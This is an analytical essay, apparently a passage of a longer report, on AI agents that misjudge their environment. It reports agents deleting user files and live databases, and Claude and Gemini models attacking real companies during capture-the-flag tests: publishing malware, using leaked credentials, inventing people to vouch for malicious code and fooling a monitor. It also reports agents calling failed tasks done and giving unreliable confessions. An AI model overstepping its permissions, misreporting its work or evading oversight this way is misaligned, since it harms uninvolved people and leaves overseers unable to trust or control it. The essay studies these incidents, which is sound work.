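In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on Windows. According to Slashdot, quoting Mashable, he asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Afterwards he couldn't find the folder or the files. He published his account as *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*.

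*Gemini CLI*, a page in the public AI Incident Database, summarises the likely sequence. The command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and a series of moves overwrote every file but one through the `mv` trap described in the first section.

The explanation is plausible, but it depends on how the agent moved the files. In the standard Windows command line, `move report.txt archive` renames the file if there is no folder called `archive`. But if the agent had used a single wildcard command that matched several files, such as `move * archive`, the command would have failed with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", just as `mv` fails in the same situation.

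Moving the files one at a time could have destroyed them, although `move` normally prompts for confirmation before replacing an existing file. No prompt appears if the command includes the option `/Y` or runs from a batch script. In PowerShell, the other common Windows shell, `move` with a wildcard renames the first file and reports an error for each of the others, unless the command includes an option to force the move. If all but one file disappeared, the agent may have moved them separately or turned off a protection, though there could be another explanation.

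The agent gave a different explanation, writing that the command to create the folder had probably failed silently and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". The two explanations can't both be complete, since an overwritten file is no longer in any location. A single file named "anuraag_xyz project", with the contents of one of the old files, would have been good evidence for overwriting.

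In either case, the agent could have listed the new folder before moving anything into it. The check takes one short command, but people rarely bother because creating a folder almost always works. On Linux, an agent can also avoid the problem without a separate check by ending the destination with a slash, since `mv report.txt archive/` fails if the folder doesn't exist.

This accident didn't depend much on the operating system, since moving files one by one is at least as dangerous on Linux, where `mv` usually replaces a file without asking. A better example of applying habits from the wrong system is a Cursor user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The user asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to another drive. The agent moved it successfully, then decided on its own to delete the empty folder left behind.

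The agent used `rmdir /s /q`, in which `/s` deletes a folder and everything in it and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. It also wrapped the command in a second layer of quotation marks, and Windows applied it to all of drive C. The user lost about 200 GB of data and had to reinstall Windows. The user wrote in the post that the drive's free space fell from 400 GB to 200 GB, but deleting files increases free space, so the user presumably meant used space.

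The post attributes the error to nested quotation marks but doesn't trace it to another system. A well-known difference between Linux and Windows could produce it, though. In Linux shells and many programming languages, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the text. The Windows command line uses the backslash to separate folder names, and a backslash by itself means the top of the current drive. A command that would be safe under the Linux rule can therefore point at an entire drive on Windows.

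Displaying the final command with `echo` before running it might have revealed the problem. Leaving out `/s` would have been an even simpler precaution. Plain `rmdir` deletes only empty folders, which was all the agent was trying to do, and returns an error for anything else.

### GitLab's wrong server

People also delete the wrong database. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which runs a website where programmers store code and track their work, deleted most of the site's live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the accident in far more detail than any of the accounts about agents.

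GitLab kept its main database on a server named `db1.cluster.gitlab.com` and a standby copy on `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`. Unusually heavy load that evening made the standby fall behind until it stopped receiving updates. To repair it, the engineers had to empty the data folder on db2 and run `pg_basebackup`, which copies the whole database from db1. One of them emptied the folder, but `pg_basebackup` hung.

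After a few attempts, `pg_basebackup` reported that db1 didn't allow enough connections. The engineers raised the limit, found that db1 wouldn't restart until they lowered another setting, and tried again. The program still hung without a useful message. Another engineer later explained that this was normal, because the program waits silently until the main server starts sending data. Neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation had made this clear. Most of the failures described so far had instead looked like success.

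At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files in db2's data folder and decided to empty it again. The command was correct for db2, but the engineer ran it on db1. Both machines had the same folder, and their names differed by one character. Typing `hostname` first would have shown which machine the engineer was on.

The engineer noticed after a second or two and stopped the command. According to GitLab's first public notice, which InfoQ (2017) reproduces, about 4.5 GB of 300 GB remained.

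The daily backups turned out not to exist. The backup program ran on a server that held no database, so a script couldn't detect which version of PostgreSQL GitLab was using and defaulted to an old one. The old version couldn't read the newer database and stopped with an error each time. The server sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail system rejected them because they lacked a form of authentication, so they never reached the people who could have fixed the problem.

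GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had made about six hours earlier to give staging fresh data for an unrelated test. Moving it back took around 18 hours because the staging disks were slow. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was on other servers and survived.

The same routine included a precaution against the email accident imagined in the first section. Whenever GitLab copied production data to staging, it removed the webhooks, which are automatic messages to outside services, so that tests wouldn't trigger them. The engineers therefore had to restore the webhooks separately after the outage.

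The GitLab case makes it harder to treat the PocketOS accident as peculiar to AI, because both involved a deletion that would have been fine, or at least much less harmful, in a neighbouring environment. But GitLab's engineer was carrying out a necessary step of an agreed repair, while the PocketOS agent had come up with the deletion on its own. The engineer also realised the mistake almost immediately and asked colleagues for help. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and may make it worse. Xu and colleagues' finding that agents almost always reported failed tasks as done gives this some support. His own customer's accident doesn't test the claim, because nothing was left to delete by the time anybody could react.

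### What an agent's confession can show

The agent's apology made the PocketOS accident famous. Crane called it a confession and treated it as proof of what had gone wrong. But a language model explains its past behaviour the same way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before, and it has no separate record of why it chose a command.

The project's rules included an instruction, in capital letters and with a swear word, never to guess. When Crane asked why the data was gone, the agent quoted this rule and said it had guessed. That explanation may be correct, but a model with the rule in its context would probably have written something similar whatever the real cause was.

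ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, raises the related question of whether he questioned the agent in the same session or a new one. In the same session, the agent could at least have reread its commands and any reasoning it had written before them, whereas in a new session it would have had only what Crane gave it. ServiceNow asked Crane about this on camera, but the written article doesn't include his answer. It does mention that he has the session log, which is much better evidence than the agent's later account. A log can show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened Railway's documentation before the deletion. It can't show for certain that the agent believed the volume belonged to staging, although a note to that effect written before the command would be stronger evidence than one written afterwards.

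Confessions can also contain simple factual errors. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was testing the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had put the project under a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. The blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got it back.

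The remark about empty queries might be a clue, because an agent that expects records and finds none could conclude that the database is broken or unused and that resetting it would do no harm. The word "panicked" adds nothing, since it is what a person might say after such an accident. Without a log of what the agent did before the deletion, it isn't clear that the agent misjudged which environment it was in, so the Replit case is weak evidence about look-alike environments.

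The rule quoted in the confession prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Crane also read the confession as an admission that the agent had broken an explicit ban, but deleting a disk at a hosting company isn't a git command, so the quoted rule, read literally, didn't cover it. The agent should obviously have applied the same caution anyway, and ServiceNow describes the rules as a more general ban on destructive commands.

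### Permissions and missing numbers

ServiceNow concludes that the systems around the model failed at PocketOS, and that the model didn't. The company sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument about permissions is sound, if incomplete. If the token couldn't delete production volumes, the agent could have made the same guess and received an error message. But the agent would also have done no damage with the token it found if it had looked up the volume or left it alone. Either change would have prevented the deletion, so the failure of the surrounding systems doesn't rule out a failure by the model.

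Loose permissions also affect which accidents become public. If an agent mistakes production for staging but has no permission to delete anything there, the mistake causes no damage worth reporting. Published accidents therefore come disproportionately from badly protected systems, and agents probably mistake their environment much more often than the number of published accidents suggests.

Accounts of disasters are also thin. The AI Incident Database entry on Gupta's files is worded as an allegation and lists one news article as its source. The account of the lost C drive comes from a forum post. The PocketOS case is much better documented, with statements from both companies, but it got that attention because Crane's post went viral, with 6.8 million views within days. GitLab kept its notes in a public document during its outage and streamed the recovery live on YouTube, whereas most firms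 that delete their own data presumably tell as few people as they can.

Nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. If the five agent accidents described here came from 10,000 tasks in which an agent could have reached live data, the rate would be an alarming one in 2,000, but if they came from ten million, it would be one in two million. Unreported accidents would raise either rate by an unknown amount. There is no comparable rate for human administrators either, so the reports can't show whether giving such work to an agent makes a disaster more or less likely.

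## Real systems taken for a simulation

Unlike the accident reports, Anthropic's review of its own security tests also counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six hit the same company, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

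Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which models mistake a real system for a fake one, because in most runs the model presumably never encountered a real system. The search also missed a batch of transcripts, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from that batch, dating from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

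All the runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden information, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact, the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The models reached the internet through this open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had exploited a flaw to break out of their test environment.

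### Why an exercise resembles the internet

People who build such exercises copy real companies because a test on an obviously fake target would show little about what a model can do to a real one. A login page or a list of employees is therefore about as likely to appear in an exercise as on the internet, so seeing one is little evidence either way. Anthropic made this point in the models' defence in July.

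Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this inclines its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. The assumption is usually correct, since a server reached from an exercise is typically a harmless copy, but a real server can look the same.

Some observations distinguish a real system from a simulation. A website's security certificate carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the site's identity. Somebody who builds a replica can invent an authority and make the test machine trust it, but can't forge a genuine authority's signature. The presence of thousands of working websites also suggests that the system is real, because nobody is likely to build that many for one exercise.

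### A real company with the right name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in the chat application of a fictional company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 steps on the intended target without success. It then searched more widely and found the live website of a real company with a nearly identical name.

The model wrote that it had found a real website, and later that the 433 accounts on it belonged to real users. It still downloaded their data and deleted an account. In all four runs, the model eventually realised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

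To find out why, Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89% of its answers it said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had permission to access the system. When they asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. It could evidently recognize this when asked, but hadn't raised the question itself. When the researchers re-ran key moments without questioning the model, it considered ownership or permission in only 1.5% of cases.

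The researchers also changed the evidence and let the model continue. It acted against the real site in about 69% of unchanged replays and in 67% when they added a registration record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had correctly identified the company but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack.

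### The year 2026 as proof of a simulation

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One of the systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's database.

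Before any of this, the model had noticed that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities behind its connections, although they were genuine, and because the computers gave the year as 2026. It took the date as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

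Among these cases, the influence of old training data is clearest in the argument from the date. A model's training data end some time before anyone uses it, so the date on a working computer should normally be later than anything the model has read about. A real server in 2026 shows 2026, and so does a simulated one unless its builder resets the clock. The date is therefore almost no evidence of whether a server is real or simulated. The model treated it as evidence only because it mistook the end of its training data for the present.

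Other runs contain the same reasoning. In stress tests that Anthropic built later, one model dismissed a date in August 2026, writing, "If this were real internet in reality (2025), the cert dates would be 2025".

The unfamiliar certificate authorities were in principle a better reason to suspect a simulation, because a replica might well use invented ones. But the model may have failed to recognise the names only because its memory was incomplete or out of date. It could have compared the certificates with published records, and it never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

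After that, Mythos 5 treated nearly everything as part of the simulation. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. It spent hundreds of steps looking for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number, which would be odd requirements for an exercise.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the original model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had to say whether the evidence was real, while the original model ignored that question in 27% of its steps. The copies also hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

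In a better test, the researchers kept the prompt the same, stopped the transcript at many points, and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by step 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. The false statement was there from the start, so it can't explain the fall. The model's own later steps and notes are a more likely cause.

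The model's beliefs may also have affected its actions less than its reasoning suggests. In replays from a point just before it committed to the package, extra evidence of a real system increased how often it wrote that the target might be real from 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading to the real registry, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

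It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. When the researchers described a question as a private note that no operator would read, its admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. They also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive.

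### A sealed copy of the internet

The third model, an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5, did investigate. Its target machine shut down after 24 hours, as its builders had configured it to, before the model had finished the task. While looking for the missing machine, the model ended up on the internet. It deliberated at length and ran experiments to determine whether what it saw was real.

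The model noted mixed evidence. A certificate authority's fingerprint matched the published one, but a well-known public storage folder was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection. It also found the date, June 2026, suspicious and suggested that the whole test ran in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA". In its reasoning, it counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system. A fresh copy of the model that saw the same items one by one counted 66%.

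The model then assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Hundreds of steps later, it saw a real company's name, decided the company was outside the exercise, and stopped the attack.

This was the best outcome of the three, but it was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. It never backed off when the real company name was replaced with a fictitious one, so the name mattered. When the researchers began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, it backed off every time.

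### What the false prompt explains

In every case, the false statement makes it reasonable to guess at first that the system is simulated. If the people who set a task say there is no internet access, a website that loads is probably part of the set-up. A careful human contestant might think the same for a while.

The statement explains little of what Opus 4.7 did after writing that the site was real. By then the model knew that the prompt was wrong on this point, and it had reason to doubt the rest of its picture of the exercise. It probably mattered more that none of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Opus 4.7 adopted its own rule that it could attack anything reachable under the right name.

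The prompt explains why Mythos 5 suspected a simulation, and the model's own expectations explain why it took the year 2026 as evidence of one. Neither explains why the model went ahead about as often when it thought the target might be real.

The research model also had no way to give up, and an agent that has to find a simulated target is more likely to mistake a real system for one. When Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four steps of losing its target. In other replays, the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. It accepted this and attacked nothing, which suggests that it could set the prompt's claim aside, but it always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated.

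The fourth incident fits this pattern. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the session going. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it entered an outside party's machine and read one person's private information. Although its prompt had also ruled out internet access, it never described its environment as simulated. But in 87% of its reasoning steps, it described what it was attacking as part of the exercise.

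The models made two different mistakes. Mythos 5 and the research model mistook real systems for fakes, while Opus 4.7 assumed a real company had agreed to take part. The early Opus 4.6 made a mistake closer to the second, though it usually thought the organisers had built the machines. Checking more carefully whether the systems were real could have corrected the first mistake, but wouldn't have helped Opus 4.7.

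### An operational failure or bad conduct

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model in a test). It argued that the models had done what the exercise asked while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief. But it criticised Mythos 5, writing that the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

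Forkast, a news site, accepted that the infrastructure had failed but said Anthropic's own data on the models' behaviour showed "a more complicated story". The objection seems right, because a wrong setting can explain how a model reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

Anthropic largely came to agree with this view. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The PocketOS agent's confession raises the same problem, although here Claude's statements came before its actions. The company now describes the models as reckless and their reasoning as biased towards whatever lets them continue. It still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented every incident, which is compatible with the models having these faults.

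Biased reasoning can also mislead the model's monitors. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as unreal. When the researchers gave it only the actions, it flagged about half.

Anthropic conducted all these experiments on its own models. It has engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the break-ins. Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that METR would be able to speak to employees, who may share confidential information. On 5 November, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation.

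### The same mistake in other tests

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helps distinguish the effect of the prompt from that of the model. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

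In the worst run, the model wrongly assumed that an unrelated software project on GitHub belonged to its target, and it submitted malicious code there. When the project's maintainer refused it, the model invented other people to vouch for the code, but the maintainer refused again. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model reasoned that the maintainers were part of the simulation, yet described other users in the same conversation as real people.

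A mistaken belief that the target is simulated explains this case less well than the PyPI one. Infobae reports that in replays where the attack was already under way, the model stopped on its own 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports AISI's finding that the model often acknowledged the likely harm and proceeded. Since the model usually continued despite evidence that the developers were real, a belief that they were simulated is at best part of the reason for the attack.

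Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, also during an exercise by Irregular that was accidentally connected to the internet. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real company, and the model entered that company's service. In two other runs, it searched for the name online, found login details belonging to different companies, and used them.

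The first case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, since a shared name led the model to a real business. The other two are looser versions of the mistake, because those companies didn't have the right name. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three runs once it realised it had entered a real service, so the company didn't regard them as misalignment. Opus 4.7 realised the same thing but carried on. Google's statement that Gemini stopped doesn't show how many earlier signs it had dismissed.

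Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, was less reassured. In RBC-Ukraine's *Вирвався в інтернет*, he describes a broader problem in which the newest models increasingly exceed what they are allowed to do and carry out real attacks.

### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic noted in July that the oldest of its three models had continued after recognising a real target, while the newest had stopped. It added that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The fourth incident weakens the pattern further, because an even older model had tried to quit eight times.

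For a better comparison, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It also set programming tasks that no model could finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved, roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
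|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Attempts to leave the sandbox mostly became rarer, but harmful acts in the exercise didn't fall steadily. Mythos 5 was far worse than the older Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.1 was much better than Mythos 5 but still somewhat worse than Opus 4.6. Results were also uneven in replays of the real incidents. At the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 4.6 declined to proceed about 85% of the time, while Opus 5 almost never declined.

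Training choices may matter more here than a model's age. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded it for accepting failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, extra training on such tasks reduced biased reasoning.

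In the simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after concluding, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a lower rate of harm could mean that a model has better judgement or that it behaves well because it suspects a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the newer models' better results.

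## Rules that change with the jurisdiction

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company it had reached as real, but it was wrong about what it was allowed to do there. An agent can make a similar mistake in ordinary office work when its permission depends on local law.

### Recording a customer call

Suppose a saleswoman at a New York software firm asks an agent to record her phone calls with customers and file a summary of each. The agent turns on recording in the firm's phone software, which saves an audio file after every call. Today's customers are in New York, Los Angeles and Munich.

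The New York call is generally lawful. The federal wiretap statute, 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(d) (govinfo, 2023), allows a private person to intercept a call they take part in, so the saleswoman's own consent is enough. New York's law works the same way.

In California, the customer has to agree to the recording too. Under *Penal Code section 632* (Public.Law), anyone who intentionally records a confidential communication without the consent of all parties risks a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, up to a year in county jail, or state prison. Section 632.7, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), covers calls that involve a cellular or cordless phone and requires everyone's consent whether or not the conversation is confidential (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2021). An agent that found only section 632 might decide that a routine sales call to a cell phone isn't confidential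 and record it without the customer's consent.

Even a California appeals court misread section 632.7. In a case where an employee of the lender LoanMe had recorded a call without the other person's consent, the court held that the section applied only to outsiders who listen in. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. An agent that carefully looked up the law between the two rulings could have found a court decision supporting the wrong answer.

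In Germany, recording another person's non-public speech without authorisation is punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine, according to the University of Kassel's English version of section 201 of the Criminal Code. An attempt is also punishable.

The request, the software and the saved file are the same for all three calls. In each case the agent correctly reports that it has recorded the call.

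### Why no command settles it

An agent can run `uname` to identify an operating system, but it has no equivalent command for finding out which law applies. A customer's phone number is a weak clue because people keep their numbers when they move. The address on file is a better clue, though the customer may be travelling.

The saleswoman's location doesn't determine which state's rule applies either. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court extended the state's rule to out-of-state callers who record Californians, according to an unsigned online guide to call recording. The brokerage firm had recorded its California clients from Georgia, where one party's consent is enough.

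Even an agent that knew where everyone was would still have to work out which court can hear a dispute and which country's law governs it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) stresses that these are separate questions. The EU has a different regulation for each, so a court in one country may have to apply the law of another.

The checks that helped agents elsewhere don't help much here. Xu and colleagues' agents caught many mistakes by reading back the entry they had just stored, but playing back the recording would only confirm that it had worked. Deleting the file wouldn't undo the offence. The customer may not find out for months, perhaps when the firm quotes the recording in a dispute over an invoice.

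The exception isn't rare, either. About one American in nine lives in California, so a call with ten customers from around the country has roughly a 70% chance of including at least one Californian. An agent that knew this and still didn't check couldn't reasonably claim that it expected a typical call. It can easily avoid the problem by asking everyone on the call for consent before recording, which should satisfy all three laws.

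### Wrong defaults and missing knowledge

If an agent records the Los Angeles call without consent, it may know California's rule but have assumed the more familiar one because nobody mentioned California. This is a wrong default, and finding out where the customer is would correct it. The agent may instead have missing knowledge, so that it would get the rule wrong even if asked about California by name. It would then have to find out where the customer is and look up the law.

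In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese and without naming a country. They ran each prompt with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator labelled which country's rules each of the 2,520 replies assumed. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%.

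The table shows the percentages for the English prompts.

| Models and instruction | US rules | Another single place | Several places | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-developed, none | 29.2 | 1.2 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| US-developed, one answer | 69.6 | 22.0 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| China-developed, none | 16.1 | 9.5 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| China-developed, one answer | 81.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

When instructed to give one answer, the seven models together assumed US rules in 74.5% of their English replies. When the prompts were in Chinese, they assumed Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies. With the one-answer instruction, the models from Chinese companies assumed US rules for English prompts even more often than the American models did. With no added instruction, they did so less often than the American models, but still about twice as often as they assumed Chinese rules. So a preference for the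 developer's home country can't be the main explanation.

The obvious explanation is that most English text about taxes or benefits describes the American system. Wang and Suresh consider this plausible, but say their test can't separate it from the effects of later training, the translation of the prompts, or hidden instructions that companies add to their services. The prompts also contain much less context than most real questions, which often include some hint of where the person lives.

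Still, real questions produce similar failures. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots and tested three models on them. Defaulting to an American perspective was among the four most common failures, although only 247 of the questions were about the law. Wang and Suresh also cite a report that Canadian accountants had to correct AI-generated tax advice based on American rules.

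None of this shows how well the models knew the other countries' rules. A few years ago, missing knowledge alone would have been a good enough explanation. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models, including ChatGPT 4 and Llama 2, more than 800,000 questions about US federal court cases. According to the summary in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), the models invented or misstated facts 58% to 88% of the time. The error rate varied with the court's location, among other things, but all the cases came from one federal system, so the study didn't test whether models confuse the laws of different places.

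*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with much newer models. It described events without revealing the country and asked what followed under the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on whether the guardian ratifies it. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's approval.

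In the simplest task, the question named the place and the model chose among several answers. In a harder task, the model had to match each place to a conclusion from a list. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the seventeen models.

| Model | China | California | Germany | All three matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 86.9 |
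| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 97.4 | 96.1 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 89.6 | 57.1 | 12.1 |

Missing knowledge is a good explanation for Qwen3-8B's results on German law, since the model got more than 40% of the questions wrong even though they named Germany. Missing knowledge can't be the main problem for the strongest models, which answered almost every question correctly when they knew the jurisdiction.

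The low matching scores suggest that a model can learn three laws and still mix them up. But Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three other models, including earlier versions of GPT and Gemini, agreed on the answer. This makes the near-perfect scores less impressive. It also makes the newer versions' failures at matching odd, so the format of the task may partly explain them.

GPT-5.6 scored about the same for China (48%), California (47%) and Germany (51%). If it had simply defaulted to American law, it should have matched California more reliably than the other places. Llama's errors are more consistent with that default, since it matched California correctly 78% of the time and China only 42%.

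Wang and Suresh also tested Qwen3-8B, which allows a rough comparison. Of the three laws in CrossLex, the model did best on China's, yet none of its 180 replies to English prompts assumed Chinese rules, compared with 38% of its replies to Chinese prompts. The law it assumes by default therefore seems to depend more on the language of the question than on which law it handles best. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests covered different topics and this is one small model.

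Knowledge of more obscure rules is also more limited. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) introduced LaborBench, which repeats each question about unemployment insurance for every US state, changing only the state's name. One question is whether people can choose to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri et al., 2026) tested legal research tools that look up statutes before they answer on 1,647 of these yes-or-no questions. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws that existed. For example, Alabama may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, but Alaska has no such statute. Westlaw AI answered yes for both and cited unrelated sections of Alaska's code. Lexis+ AI listed neither state, so it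 missed the Alabama law, and its correct answer for Alaska doesn't show that it could tell the two states apart.

Every question named the state, so these errors didn't come from defaulting to the wrong one. Afane and colleagues attribute them to the tools failing to find the relevant provision or misreading the provisions they did find. A third tool, STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped to build, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after the researchers corrected the official answers, from which government lawyers had omitted real provisions. They made these corrections only for STARA, so the 92% isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores.

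Models therefore have both problems, but probably in different cases. California's consent rule and section 201 are well known, so a leading model that records the call anyway more likely failed to recall the consent rule than never learned it. For an obscure provision in a small state's code, missing knowledge is more likely. None of these studies compared answers to the same questions with and without the place named, which would show how much each problem contributes.

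### A warning is not a check

Models often warn people that laws vary, which may make wrong defaults less harmful. Wang and Suresh's results partly support this. With no added instruction, roughly 70% of English replies from American models and 74% of those from Chinese models either compared several places or stuck to general principles. Not all of these were warnings, but most of the replies didn't present American rules as the only ones.

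A warning works because a person reads it before acting. If a chatbot tells a saleswoman that some places require everyone's consent to record a call, she can ask her customer in Munich before recording. But if an agent records the call and then puts the warning in its summary, she learns about the problem too late to ask.

An agent also has to decide whether to start the recording, whereas a model writing a paragraph can simply compare the laws of three countries. The models that had to give one answer faced a similar choice, and they mostly stopped comparing countries and picked one. Unlike them, an agent can usually stop and ask a question.

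Models' words are an unreliable guide to their actions in other situations. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The versions with tools also mentioned specific tools, so the wording may explain some of the difference. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports cases where a model refused in its text but carried out the forbidden action in the same interaction. An agent that warns about recording laws while it records would be similar, but neither study tested laws that vary by place.

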